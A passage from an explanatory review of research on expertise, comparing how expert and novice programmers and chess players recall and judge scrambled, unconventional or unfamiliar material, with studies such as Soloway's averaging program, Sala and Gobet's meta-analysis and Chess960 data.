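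CHREST also failed to reproduce how much less people recall when the lines are out of order. Its recall was about the same for working programs, shuffled modules and shuffled lines, and dropped clearly only when every symbol was out of place. Gobet and Oliver conclude that programmers also use the meaning of the code, which this version of CHREST cannot represent. They suggest that turning on the model's templates, which they had switched off, might close the gap. So far, small patterns can explain why experts keep some advantage on shuffled code, but not why working order helps them so much.

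### Can programmers put the lines back in order?

A reader can sometimes work out the original order of a shuffled program, whereas a shuffled chess position contains no clues to where the pieces stood. For example, a line that adds to a total must come after the line that sets the total to zero, and a programmer who notices this can restore part of the order.

In 1981 the psychologist Beth Adelson reported an experiment with shuffled lines of code that programmers had an unusually good chance of reassembling. According to Gobet and Oliver's summary, she mixed up 16 lines from three complete programs and showed them one at a time for 20 seconds each. Five lecturers and five undergraduates then wrote down what they could remember, going through the whole procedure nine times. The lecturers recalled more and wrote the lines down in longer runs, averaging 3.5 lines between pauses against the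 students' 2.4. Adelson concluded that the lecturers grouped lines by what they did, while the students grouped them by how they looked. She thought the lecturers had done better than chess masters do on random boards because her lines came from only three programs, which gave them more to reassemble than lines from 16 different programs would have.

Longer time limits also make programmers more likely to reassemble what they see. Chess players usually see a random board for five or ten seconds, but programmers get minutes. Shneiderman expected that people who had just seen his working program might try to organise the shuffled one instead of memorising it, so he varied the order of the two listings. An expert's advantage on shuffled code may therefore come partly from problem-solving as well as from memory for familiar patterns.

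The closest modern replication is Nicole de Groot's student thesis at Leiden University, *What's in a chunk?*, which moved McKeithen and colleagues' experiment online during the COVID-19 pandemic and replaced ALGOL W with Java. Her 67 participants saw a program once for 2 minutes and 40 seconds, in working or scrambled order, then had four minutes to type what they remembered. She found no significant effect of skill or scrambling and no significant interaction between them (p = .89). She calls the effects "marginally significant" in the abstract, but none of her results is close to even marginally significant.

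This experiment was probably too insensitive to detect a difference between skill levels, so its result doesn't count against the earlier findings. Only four participants were novices, and 40 of the other 63 classed themselves as experts. They worked at home without supervision, and the scoring program treated every typing error as a wrong word. Three of the four measures were based on a list of the different words each person had typed, and a shuffled program contains the same words as the original. The experiment also failed to find that working code is easier to remember than scrambled code, which several earlier researchers had found.

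Nicole de Groot noticed that some people who had seen the scrambled version typed parts of it in roughly the right order. She did not measure how often this happened or whether more experienced participants were more likely to do it.

### The evidence from all fields together

Each experiment tested few experts, so the best evidence comes from combining the experiments. Sala and Gobet (2016) searched for every study from 1973 to early 2015 in which people of different skill levels recalled scrambled material from their own field (*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*). They found 55 experiments, and the experts did better in 49. If skill made no difference, the chance of 49 or more would be about one in a billion.

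In the 28 of these samples where it could be calculated, covering 903 people, the average correlation between skill and recall was .41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If there are equal numbers of experts and novices and the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a correlation of .41 means that a randomly picked expert will outscore a randomly picked novice about 74 times in 100. With no correlation, it would be 50 times in 100. The last column of the table gives the same conversion for each field.

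| Field | Samples | Correlation | 95 per cent interval | Expert beats novice, times in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | .42 | .25 to .56 | 74 |
| Music | 5 | .69 | .35 to .86 | 91 |
| Programming | 6 | .36 | .21 to .49 | 71 |
| Sports | 3 | .30 | −.04 to .58 | 67 |
| Other | 3 | .24 | −.09 to .52 | 64 |
| All | 28 | .41 | .29 to .51 | 74 |

The figure for programming comes from six samples totaling 222 people, nearly half of them in Guerin and Matthews's study. The samples include Barfield's and Adelson's experiments but not Shneiderman's or McKeithen and colleagues'. The interval excludes zero, so programmers as a group do keep an advantage on shuffled lines. We can't safely conclude that they keep less of an advantage than chess players do, because the two intervals overlap widely and Sala and Gobet raised only the chess correlations to correct for information lost when researchers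 sort players into groups.

The expert advantage on scrambled material was larger in music than in the other fields because a random sequence of notes often contains a run that a musician knows. In the experiments by the psychologist John Sloboda, which supplied four of the five music samples, people saw five notes on a stave, each in one of nine positions. That allows only 9⁵, or 59,049, different sequences, far fewer than the ways of placing 25 chess pieces on 64 squares. Two of the music samples could also exaggerate the advantage, since some of Sloboda's novices had no musical training and the novices in an experiment by Knecht recalled nothing. When Sala and Gobet left these two out, the advantage was still larger in music than in the other fields, and the overall correlation fell only to .39.

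The overall figure is probably too high for a different reason. Small studies produce erratic results, which can be well above or below the true value. If researchers publish only the high ones, the published small studies will lean towards large effects, as they did here. Sala and Gobet used a method called trim and fill, which estimates how many low results are missing, adds them as mirror images of the high ones and recalculates the average. It added eight results and lowered the correlation to .29, or about 67 times in 100 by the same conversion. The correction is a guess about unseen studies, and the true figure could be higher or lower, but the interval around the corrected correlation, .17 to .41, still excludes zero.

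Sala and Gobet list other limits. There were too few studies to test whether age or level of expertise changed the result, and researchers in different fields scrambled their material in different ways. Most studies did not report how reliable their recall tests were, so the analysis could not correct for measurement error, which normally makes correlations look weaker than they are. Viewing time also varied by field, from less than a tenth of a second in one of the music experiments to ten minutes for Guerin and Matthews's program, so differences between fields may partly reflect how long people saw the material.

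The analysis also covers only scrambled material. It shows that the advantage does not vanish, but not how far it shrinks, because Sala and Gobet did not calculate the same correlation for working programs or real chess positions. For programming, the best direct comparisons are still experiments like Shneiderman's, in which the most experienced group kept about a quarter of its lead one time and three quarters the next.

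As with chess, Sala and Gobet think the most likely explanation is that some familiar patterns survive scrambling by chance. They also consider whether experts have better working memory, the ability to hold and use information over short periods, which might have helped them become experts. They doubt it because working memory declines with age, and the experts in many of the studies were older than the novices. That argument is weaker for programmers than for some other experts. Guerin and Matthews's experts had only about four more years of experience than their novices. If they were also only about four years older, ageing would hardly have cancelled out a real difference in working memory.

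## What happens when a program works but is written in an unusual way?

Experienced programmers often read an unusual program as if it were the ordinary version. In a 1983 experiment, only 3 of 44 advanced students could supply a missing line in an oddly written program, while most of a similar group could do so for the conventional version. Experiments with shuffled lines could not have shown this, because a shuffled program does nothing, so there is no correct interpretation for readers to miss. Later experiments in Python and JavaScript had more mixed results, with some unusual code confusing experienced readers more than beginners and some confusing them less.

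### How to write an odd program that works

Soloway and colleagues made programs less plan-like in two ways. They either used plans that programmers seldom choose for the task or altered a common plan, usually so that one piece of code did two jobs. They illustrated both ways with three Pascal versions of the program that averages numbers until it reads the end marker 99999.

The most typical of the three programs uses a `WHILE` loop. It reads the first number before the loop starts and tests each number at the top, so it leaves the loop before adding the marker to the total. The next program uses a `REPEAT` loop, which tests at the bottom, after the addition, so it needs an `IF` inside the loop to keep the marker out of the total. Programmers often use `REPEAT` loops and `IF` tests that skip a value, but Soloway and colleagues considered the combination less typical for this problem.

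The odd program has no `IF`, so its loop includes the marker in both the sum and the count. To cancel this out, the program starts the sum at −99999 and the count at −1.

The table follows the two `REPEAT` programs through the inputs 10, 20 and 99999.

| Number just read | Ordinary version (sum, count) | Odd version (sum, count) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0, 0 | −99999, −1 |
| 10 | 10, 1 | −99989, 0 |
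| 20 | 30, 2 | −99969, 1 |
| 99999 | 30, 2 | 30, 2 |

Both programs then divide 30 by 2 and print 15. But the odd version's sum and count look wrong until the last step. A reader who checks it after two numbers will find a sum of −99969 and a count of 1, and could reasonably conclude that it has a bug.

Soloway and colleagues ranked the programs using textbooks, articles on good style and their own experience of teaching Pascal, without counting how often programmers wrote each version. The missing count hardly matters for the program whose sum starts at −99999, but the ranking of the other two depends on the language and the period. A Python programmer today would probably write neither loop, because Python has built-in functions for the sum and length of a list.

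### Three correct answers out of 44

Soloway and colleagues recruited students who had reached at least the end of their second semester of programming, and called them advanced programmers. They gave 47 of them the `REPEAT` program with the `IF`, and 44 the odd program. The line that set the count's starting value was blank, and the students had to write the line that most reasonably completed the program, without being told what the program was for.

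With the ordinary version, 37 of the 47 students (79 per cent) correctly wrote `Count := 0`. With the odd version, 3 of the 44 (7 per cent) correctly wrote `Count := -1`. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far such counts depart from what we'd expect if the version made no difference, was 47.7, and anything above 3.8 would have been statistically significant. The running text of the 1983 paper reports more correct answers for the odd version. This must be a slip, because the paper's table shows the opposite, its whole argument depends on the table, and the table's counts reproduce the figure of 47.7.

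Students who completed the ordinary version correctly took an average of 2.26 minutes. On the odd version, the three who answered correctly averaged 3.98 minutes, and the 41 who answered incorrectly averaged 2.42. Soloway and colleagues emphasised that a correct answer took longer on the odd version, and the interaction between version and correctness was significant (F = 4.50). But that comparison depends on three people, and the average for all 44 readers of the odd version was only about 2.5 minutes.

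The other 41 took only about ten seconds longer than the students who had completed the ordinary version correctly, although `Sum := -99999` was directly above the blank. If they noticed something was odd, most didn't spend long working out why.

The usual measures of program complexity predicted the opposite result. The odd version has fewer lines and less nesting, and it scores as simpler on Maurice Halstead's measure, which is based on the number and variety of symbols in a program. None of these measures accounts for what a reader expects to see. This pair of programs shows that removing a line can make a program much harder to understand, though one pair isn't enough to show that the measures are bad in general.

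### Why the content of the wrong answers matters

The 1983 experiment showed that the odd program was harder for advanced students, but it included no beginners, so it couldn't show whether beginners would have been affected less. Soloway and Ehrlich added that comparison in 1984, again using a fill-in-the-blank task with ordinary and odd versions of each program.

According to Détienne, experts scored higher than novices overall, and participants scored higher on the ordinary versions of the programs than on the unusual ones. The experts' scores fell more than the novices' on the unusual versions, as the plan-based theory predicts.

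Détienne reports the direction of these differences but not the scores, so her account doesn't show how close the experts came to novice level. In the 1983 counts for the averaging program, though, advanced students scored 7 per cent, so they can't have been more than 7 percentage points ahead of any other group. With only 44 students, the true score could have been higher, but probably not above 19 per cent. They must have lost most of whatever advantage they had on the ordinary version.

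A score so close to zero also makes the result harder to interpret. To write `Count := -1`, a reader must notice that the loop adds the marker to the sum, see that the −99999 cancels it, and work out that the count will also end up one too high. Perhaps almost anyone would fail this small puzzle. If so, a narrower gap would not be evidence for plans.

The wrong answers help to separate these explanations. If the program were merely hard, they should have varied widely. If people were relying on a counter plan, they should have written `Count := 0`, because counters start at zero. Détienne reports that the experts did tend to give the answer that fitted the plan, even when the program didn't follow it. The 1983 paper doesn't list its 41 wrong answers, so we can't tell how many of those students made the same mistake.

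In the averaging program, `Count := 0` is a particularly bad mistake because it looks reasonable. The program would still run, but with the inputs 10, 20 and 99999, the count would end at 3 and the program would print 10 instead of 15. The expert made this mistake because they knew the counter plan, while someone who had never learned it might have realized they were stuck.

Experts can also remember a program as more typical than it was. In the second of their two 1984 studies, Soloway and Ehrlich had people study a program and write it down word for word, and they took the results as further support for plans. In Détienne's own experiments, experts recalled a program after checking it for errors. One program controlled a `repeat` loop with a flag, a variable that records whether something has happened. Most of the experts had expected a `while` loop as they read, and one of them later recalled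 a `while` loop. Others recalled a counter named J as I. Another remembered a separate routine for creating stock records, which the program didn't have but stock programs usually do. These are individual cases, so we can't tell from them how often experts misremember code.

### When experience still helps

Experienced readers can sometimes resist a misleading cue. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1982) gave novices and more advanced programmers a loop that ran ten times and printed the square root of a number N each time. Just before taking the square root, the program made N positive if it was negative. The line that gave N its value was blank.

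The check for negative numbers would be pointless if N could never be negative, so N probably comes from outside the program, and the natural way to complete the program is `Read(N)`. In a second version, Soloway and Ehrlich added the line `N := 0` before the loop. This suggests a different plan, in which the program calculates each new value of N from the last, perhaps with `N := N + 1`. But then N would never be negative, so the check would be pointless.

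Novices chose `Read(N)` less often when the line was added, a statistically significant drop. The advanced programmers chose it about as often as before, but they were slower than the novices on the version with the conflict, after being faster on the version without it. Soloway and Ehrlich's explanation is that only the advanced programmers noticed that the two plans conflicted.

Experienced readers of the square-root program had to choose between two familiar plans, and they knew enough to choose well. In the averaging program, no familiar plan led to −1. This difference could explain why the two results seem at odds. Experience may help readers decide which convention applies but be much less useful when none does.

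A reader with no plan to rely on can still work through a program step by step with actual numbers. Détienne describes a study by Widowski and Eyferth in which experts read ordinary programs largely from their expectations but worked out unusual ones from the details. She and Soloway also had experts think aloud while filling in blanks. The experts ran parts of a program in their heads to check that two plans weren't interfering with each other, whether or not the program was conventional. They typically did this with programs that compute an average, and Détienne and Soloway suggest that the experts knew from experience that a counter in a loop often causes trouble.

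That method would have worked on the odd averaging program. Anyone who tried it with two numbers and `Count := 0` would have ended with a count of 3. The three students who found the right answer may have done this, which would explain why they took nearly four minutes. So experts have a way to understand unconventional code, but to use it they have to suspect that they need it.

### How far the Pascal results reach

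The programs in the averaging experiment were about a dozen lines long, and the "advanced" readers were students who might have had only two semesters of programming. Professionals have seen far more odd code but would also have stronger expectations, so it isn't obvious whether they would have done better or worse.

Withholding the program's purpose made the task less like ordinary work, where programmers usually know roughly what a program is for and can run it. A comment such as "start low to cancel the end marker" might have removed most of the difficulty. Détienne cites an experiment by Norcio in which people were better at filling in the first line of a block of code when a comment came before it, and the missing count was in a similar position, at the start of the calculation.

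Still, the program's purpose was not hard to guess, because the program stored its result in a variable called `Average`, calculated as the sum divided by the count. Of the students who saw the ordinary version, 79 per cent completed it correctly with no more information than that.

Studies that use short programs may also exaggerate how much experts rely on plans. Rist asked programmers to group the lines of a program that "did the same thing". Experts did this almost entirely by plan, but with more complex programs they used plans less and relied more on loops and branches. In an experiment that Détienne also describes, Pennington found that after reading a short program, people were faster and more accurate at answering questions about the order in which it ran than questions about what its parts were for. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructing and the development of expertise in computer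 programming*, and Gilmore and Green raised broader doubts about how much plans can explain about programming skill.

### Ten small programs in Python

*What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine, 2013) reports the closest modern test of the 1984 result. The experiment had 162 participants, 130 of them recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They averaged two years of Python experience, and 94 had a year or less. Each participant had to predict the exact output of ten short programs. The programs came in two or three versions with small differences, and several of these differences went against what an experienced reader would expect.

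| Program | What was unusual | Effect on readers | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| `between` | The last step used the original lists instead of the filtered ones | 22 per cent answered as if it used the filtered ones | More experienced readers made this error more often |
| `overload` | A plus sign added numbers twice, then joined two pieces of text | No clear effect on accuracy | More experienced programmers slowed down more |
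| `order` | Functions appeared in a different order from their use | Slower reading | Experience reduced the delay |
| `scope` | Functions named `add_1` and `twice` changed nothing | About half answered wrongly | More experienced readers made the usual error less often |
| `counting` | Blank lines separated the last line of a loop from the rest | 59 per cent misread the loop, against 15 per cent without the blank lines | No significant effect |
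| `initvar` | A sum and a product began from unusual values | Scores were no lower | None found |

The result for `between` most resembles Soloway and Ehrlich's. The program picked out the numbers within a certain range from each of two lists, then printed the numbers that the two full lists had in common, so the right answer for this last step was 8, 9 and 0. Many people assumed that it compared only the numbers just picked out, and answered 8. One participant explained afterwards that using the filtered lists had seemed the logical next step.

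If the odds ratio Hansen and colleagues report applies to each year of Python experience, the chance of this error was about 12 per cent for someone new to the language and 36 per cent for someone with four years' experience. But the researchers had expected experienced programmers to do better on this program, and they tested many effects across the ten programs, so one or two surprising results could have come up by chance. They also could not show that the unexpected last step in `between` caused the error, because both versions of the program included it.

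The `scope` program gave the opposite result, although it also broke a convention. It passed the number 4 to functions called `add_1` and `twice`, but the functions never returned their results, so the program printed 4. People who trusted the names answered 22. The same kind of calculation puts the chance of that answer at about 56 per cent for someone new to Python and about 25 per cent for someone with four years' experience. Experienced readers had presumably learned to look out for functions that fail to return a value, a common mistake in Python.

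The unusual version of `order` slowed a reader with no Python experience by about 21 seconds. The delay shrank by about 7 seconds for each year of experience, so it would disappear after three years. Real programs often define functions in one order and use them in another. Hansen and colleagues conclude that experience helps when programmers have learned to watch for a particular irregularity and can hurt when they haven't. Their explanation fits the results well, though they proposed it after seeing the data.

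The `initvar` program looks like a direct test of the averaging result. The ordinary version multiplied the numbers 1 to 4 together, starting from 1, and added them up, starting from 0. One altered version started the sum from 1, and another also started the product from 0. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced readers to overlook the altered values and make more errors. Instead, people scored lowest on the ordinary version, with 7.1 points out of 10, against 7.7 with one altered value and 8.7 with two. This is probably because the ordinary version requires some arithmetic to reach 24, while anything multiplied by 0 is 0.

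This is consistent with the 1983 experiment because the tasks were different. Soloway and colleagues hid the unusual starting value and asked people to infer it, while Hansen and colleagues printed it in the program and asked people to calculate with it. Readers seem able to use an odd value they can see, at least in a nine-line program, even if they wouldn't have guessed it.

The experienced readers' better results on `order` and `scope` may also come partly from skills that don't depend on familiar patterns. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) concludes that pattern recognition can't fully explain why experts understand programs better. Novices also have trouble following a program's execution step by step and finding the parts that matter. An expert who is better at both will keep some advantage on code that matches no plan.

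### Names, loops and confusing details

More recent experiments have altered programs in ways no sensible programmer would. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied obfuscation, in which software rewrites a program so that it works as before but is hard for people to read. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each student answered twelve questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of change.

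| Version of the code | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 38 |
| Meaningless names | 21 | 53 |
| Misleading names | 26 | 50 |
| Disguised order of execution | 26 | 43 |
| Meaningless names and disguised order | 16 | 48 |

The JavaScript results are as expected, but in Python every kind of obfuscation seemed to help. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, and that students read more carefully without them. Chance is at least as good an explanation. Each figure comes from about 60 answers, and by a rough calculation, if the names had no effect, the probability of a difference as large as that between 38 and 53 per cent would be about one in ten. For the drop from 43 to 21 per cent in JavaScript, the probability is nearer one in sixty. Even in the original versions, Nguyen and colleagues had replaced each function's name,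 the most helpful name of all, with a neutral one.

Answer times are easier to connect with the earlier work. When the names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, while for most other versions correct answers were faster. Correct answers were also slower than wrong ones for the odd averaging program, as one would expect if people make mistakes by accepting the first interpretation that comes to mind.

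None of the students was a professional, and experience made a clear difference only in Python. Students with no Python experience got 32 per cent of the Python questions right, those with up to a year 51 per cent, and those with more than a year 52 per cent. For JavaScript, the figures were 25, 27 and 30 per cent. These averages combine original and altered code, so they don't show whether obfuscation reduced the advantage of the more experienced students.

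Professionals do have trouble with much milder oddities. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) describes an experiment in which 220 professional programmers interpreted short pieces of code that did similar things in different ways. They found loops that count down harder to understand than loops that count up, and conditions containing "not" harder than conditions without it. Counting down is no more complicated for the computer, but it is less common. The experiment shows that professionals depend on the usual forms, but it didn't compare levels of skill, so it doesn't show whether they depend on them more than beginners do.

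An "atom of confusion" is a small piece of code that is unambiguous to a computer but that people tend to misread. One example is an `else` indented to line up with the wrong `if`. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) cites experiments in several programming languages in which such code slowed readers down and led to more errors. Many of the original examples came from a contest for deliberately unreadable programs, so they may be more confusing than the code programmers usually see at work.

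Code written for ordinary use can also mislead. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes a study by Avidan and Feitelson in which the variable names developers had chosen for their own code were worse for readers than consecutive letters of the alphabet. The developers presumably meant the names to help, but a reader may trust a plausible name without checking what the variable does, as they would have to if it were called `a`.

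## Can strong players still judge positions they cannot memorise?

Strong players still choose better moves than weaker players on scrambled boards, even when they remember the boards hardly any better. They also spot checks and threats faster. The experiments are small, though, and strong players judge unfamiliar positions less well than familiar ones. In one study, the loss was equivalent to about 200 Elo points.

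Psychologists test recall largely because it is easy to score, but chess players study positions to find good moves. If judgement depended on familiar patterns as heavily as recall does, a master would judge a strange position little better than a club player would.

### Choosing a move on a scrambled board

The psychologists Holding and Reynolds tested recall and judgement together in 1982, using a method that Barr (2024) describes in *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*. They recruited 24 players, four from each of six American rating classes, with class averages from 1065 to 2129. They made three boards, leaving out a bishop, a knight and two pawns from each side. The 24 pieces on each board are roughly what remains after 20 to 25 moves of a normal game.

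Holding and Reynolds placed the pieces using a table of random numbers, but rejected any board on which a king was in check, a pawn stood on the first or last rank, a pawn attacked a piece, or an undefended piece was under attack. The resulting semi-random boards looked nothing like real games, but nobody could find a good move just by taking an unprotected piece.

Each player saw a board for eight seconds and tried to rebuild it. The experimenter corrected any mistakes, and the player quickly judged which side was better and by how much. The player then had three minutes to choose a move for White and two more to set out the moves that should follow. Finally, the player evaluated the position again.

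Recall did not correlate significantly with rating, but stronger players still chose better moves. Players also tended to move pieces they had failed to remember, the opposite of what we'd expect if they based their choices on the patterns they had recalled. This may simply be because the experimenter had just put the forgotten pieces on their correct squares, which could have drawn attention to them.

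Holding offered his SEEK theory, named for search, evaluation and knowledge, as an alternative to chunking. He thought that chess skill lay mainly in search, in which a player imagines a move, the opponent's likely replies and his own answers to them, then judges the resulting positions. A player can do this even from a position that could never occur in a game. For example, a white knight that lands on c7 still attacks a black king on e8 and a black queen on a8.

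Gobet and Simon replied in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that SEEK lacked mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. A typical middle-game position allows thirty or more moves, and each of those allows about thirty replies, so a player who looks just one move ahead for each side faces some 900 positions. The player needs some way to pick out the few worth examining. De Groot's masters had chosen better moves without calculating more deeply, which also suggests that they knew which moves to examine.

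The 1982 experiment can't settle this dispute, partly because it could easily have missed a small difference in recall. In other experiments, players recalled about one more piece from random boards for every 400 Elo points, so the strongest class should have recalled only two or three more pieces than the weakest. If players of similar strength differ by about 1.5 pieces, as they did in Gobet and Waters's experiment, a study of 24 people would miss a difference of that size about one time in four.

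Players also had only eight seconds to memorise the board but three minutes to choose a move. Gobet and Simon point out that when Lories showed players the same boards for a full minute in 1987, the stronger players did recall more. Holding and Reynolds's stronger players may therefore have found useful patterns while choosing their move, after the recall test. Their experiment shows that judgement doesn't depend on what a player can memorise in eight seconds, but it leaves open how much judgement depends on patterns.

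Barr used nearly the same rules to make four random boards and scored players' moves with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. He compared players rated above 1900 with players rated below 1400, five in each group, and gave them four minutes a move. On the random boards, the stronger group found 5 good moves in 20 attempts and the weaker group found 2. Two other groups of five saw the real positions from which Barr had taken the pieces. The stronger of these groups found 6 good moves and the weaker found 3.

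The stronger players led by three moves on both kinds of board. With five players in a group, either lead could be luck. The average value of the moves on random boards separates the groups less clearly, at 0.46 for the stronger players and 0.37 for the weaker ones on Stockfish's scale. However, a single excellent move by one weaker player supplied more than nine tenths of that group's total.

### Spotting checks and threats

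Before players can calculate well, they have to see what the pieces are attacking. Pertti Saariluoma tested this in the 1980s by asking players to decide as fast as they could whether a king was in check, or whether one side could give checkmate in one move. *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking* (Saariluoma, 2001) reviews the results. Masters were faster and more accurate than novices at finding both checks and mates. Experts were also quicker to count the bishops and knights on a board. Their advantage remained when he randomised the positions.

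The experts' advantage disappeared only when players had to count all the pieces. Counting uses the same board and also rewards seeing it quickly, but players can do it without telling a bishop from a rook. This suggests that the advantage depended on telling the pieces apart and knowing what each one does, rather than simply on being faster or more motivated in general.

Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, repeated the counting tasks with eight experts and 15 novices. The experts' average rating was 2108, about three standard deviations (of 200 Elo points each) above the theoretical average of 1500. Players had to say whether a board held exactly four knights and bishops or, in the control task, exactly 15 pieces. Each task used 20 real positions and 20 random ones, in which any piece could stand on any square.

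The experts did better than the novices at finding knights and bishops on both real and randomised boards, but no better at counting all the pieces. Randomising the boards still slowed the experts down. On real positions they looked straight at the knights and bishops, while novices also looked at irrelevant pieces. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that experts use two kinds of knowledge. They use familiar patterns to predict where a knight is likely to be, which doesn't work on a randomised board. They also know the individual pieces so well that they can identify one slightly away from where they are looking, even on a randomised board.

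An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this result. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) measured how much of a board players could take in around the point where they were looking, using boards that flickered while one detail changed. Experts took in a much larger area than weaker players on real positions, but not on random ones. The tasks may explain the difference, because noticing a change requires keeping track of many pieces at once, which patterns make easier, whereas finding a knight only requires recognising that piece.

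Experts also seem to see lines of attack differently. Saariluoma cites experiments in which novices took longer to see a threat when the two pieces stood farther apart, as if they were tracing the path across the board. Experts showed little sign of this. He also found that in real games experts very seldom left a piece where the opponent could simply take it, while novices often did.

The rules of chess determine whether a king is in check, so the answer is just as definite on a random board. But much of a master's judgement rests on how similar games have gone. For example, a master may prefer White because Black's pawns will be weak thirty moves later. Saariluoma's tasks show that experts can still spot immediate threats on scrambled boards, but the tasks don't test this longer-range judgement.

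### Positions from someone else's opening

Masters specialise in particular openings, and each opening tends to lead to its own kinds of position, so researchers can give strong players meaningful positions that they don't know well. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, compared expert players of similar overall strength who specialised in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems both inside and outside their specialism.

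Players did better at both recall and problem-solving within their specialism, where they performed at about the level of players one standard deviation (roughly 200 Elo points) stronger. Unfamiliarity impaired problem-solving about as much as recall, so it affected judgement as well as memory.

A strong player who loses 200 points is still well ahead of a much weaker one. Suppose a player rated 2400 faces a problem from an unfamiliar opening, and a player rated 2000 specialises in that opening. If specialising is worth 200 points, the stronger player's lead shrinks from 400 points to 200. A specialist rated 2200 would be level with the 2400 player. With a lead of d points, the stronger player's expected score under Elo's formula is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>), which is 91 per cent for 400 points and 76 per cent for 200. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because the experiment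 measured recall and problem-solving, not game results.

The players also examined fewer moves, and in more depth, within their specialism than outside it. This fits Gobet and Simon's side of the argument with Holding. Players who know a type of position can dismiss most moves at once and spend their time on the rest. Without that knowledge they can still calculate, but they spend more of their effort working out which moves to consider.

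### Chess960

Chess960 stops all players from relying on memorised openings by randomising the starting position. The pawns start on their usual squares, but the pieces behind them are in random order, and Black's arrangement mirrors White's. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed it in 1996 to remove the advantage of memorisation while keeping the strategic depth of chess.

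The two bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and the king must start between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then six squares for the queen and ten ways to place the knights on the remaining five squares. The king and rooks can fill the last three squares in only one way, so there are 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 arrangements, including the ordinary one.

Players keep using their opening knowledge even when it may no longer apply. Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025), in *The Memory Premium*, studied the opening moves of nearly 150,000 experienced chess players in their first game of Chess960 on the website Lichess. They rated every available move with a chess program and checked each player's record to see which first moves the player had already used in ordinary chess. Players were 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to choose a familiar move than an equally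 good unfamiliar one. That is a strong preference, since players chose the average available move only about 5 per cent of the time. By comparison, they were only about 3.2 points more likely to choose some of the best moves than some of the worst.

The preference for familiar moves was about twice as strong among inexperienced players as among experienced ones. This may be because stronger players look harder at the position. But Salant and colleagues counted a move as familiar if the player had used it even once, and someone with thousands of games has probably tried most first moves, so "familiar" may not mean much for that player.

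Relying on memory usually did little harm. Players' familiar moves were better on average than their unfamiliar ones, and tended to be worse only when the starting position least resembled the ordinary one. Players seem to drop their old habits only partly in such positions. Their preference for familiar moves also weakened with practice, settling at about 2.5 points after about 25 games.

The first move is a small part of the game, so it would be more useful to know how well ordinary ratings predict results. *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* (TarjeiJS, 2025) reports on the first rating list for Freestyle Chess, another name for Chess960. The list covered 578 players and five major events. Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana held the top three places, in the same order as on the ordinary list. Gukesh Dommaraju, the world champion in ordinary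 chess, was 26th, 21 places below his usual rank.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsen started on 2830 points, so the organisers evidently did not start everyone at the same low level. If they took starting ratings from ordinary chess, the two lists would have begun in the same order, and five events would not have changed it much. Gukesh's fall may not mean much either, because only 70 points separated 5th place, his usual rank, from 26th, and a few bad games could drop a player many places. A better test would compare how often the higher-rated player wins in each form of chess when the gap in ordinary rating is the same.

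Ratings also can't show whether everybody plays worse at Chess960, because they depend on results against other players. If Chess960 weakened all players equally, their ratings would stay the same. However, the rating of a player who relied unusually heavily on familiar positions should drop. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a small neural network that learned to choose moves without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2054 at fast ordinary chess on Lichess but only 1539 at Chess960, playing against other programs. The drop of 515 points is only approximate because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents, but it is what we'd expect of a player that has learned many patterns and can't calculate when they fail.

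For human players, Chess960 is a much milder change than a random board. The pieces move as usual, the pawns start in their usual formation, and a castled king ends up on the same square as in ordinary chess. Positions look more like those from ordinary games as the players bring out their pieces, and by the middle game a master can again recognise a castled king behind its pawns or a bishop trapped by its own side. So even if ordinary ratings predicted Chess960 results perfectly, that would mainly show that strong players can manage without memorised openings, not that they could manage if the familiar patterns never returned.

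## Do experts still find errors when the conventions are broken?

Hardly anyone seems to have tested directly whether experts keep their advantage at finding errors in unconventional work. There is more evidence on whether they notice that work is unconventional. Experienced programmers are much better than beginners at noticing code that breaks the rules of the language, though the results are less clear for code that works but looks odd.

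These two tasks can conflict. In the odd averaging program, a reader who checks the code against convention will question the correct starting count of −1 and accept the wrong value, 0.

Researchers could measure experts' advantage at finding errors by planting the same bug in a conventional program and an unconventional one, then asking experts and novices to look for it. The closest debugging experiments added bugs to ordinary programs. They show how much experts use conventions to find errors, but not how well experts find errors without them.

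### Finding bugs in ordinary programs

Conventions can make a missing piece of code stand out. In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) asked 16 professional programmers to debug a conventional COBOL program that printed a sales report. Whenever the report reached a new branch, salesperson or customer, the program set a flag to "yes", printed the new number and set the flag back to "no". Vessey removed one of these resets, so the report repeated numbers it should have printed only once. The other two resets remained a few lines away, so a reader who recognised the pattern had a good chance of noticing the missing one.

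Vessey concluded that experts read the program in larger chunks and tried to understand the whole system before going into detail, while novices worked more erratically. But the finding that novices worked more erratically partly follows from how she classified people. She separated experts from novices by how smoothly they worked, measured by how often they changed activity, rechecked the problem or moved to another part of the program.

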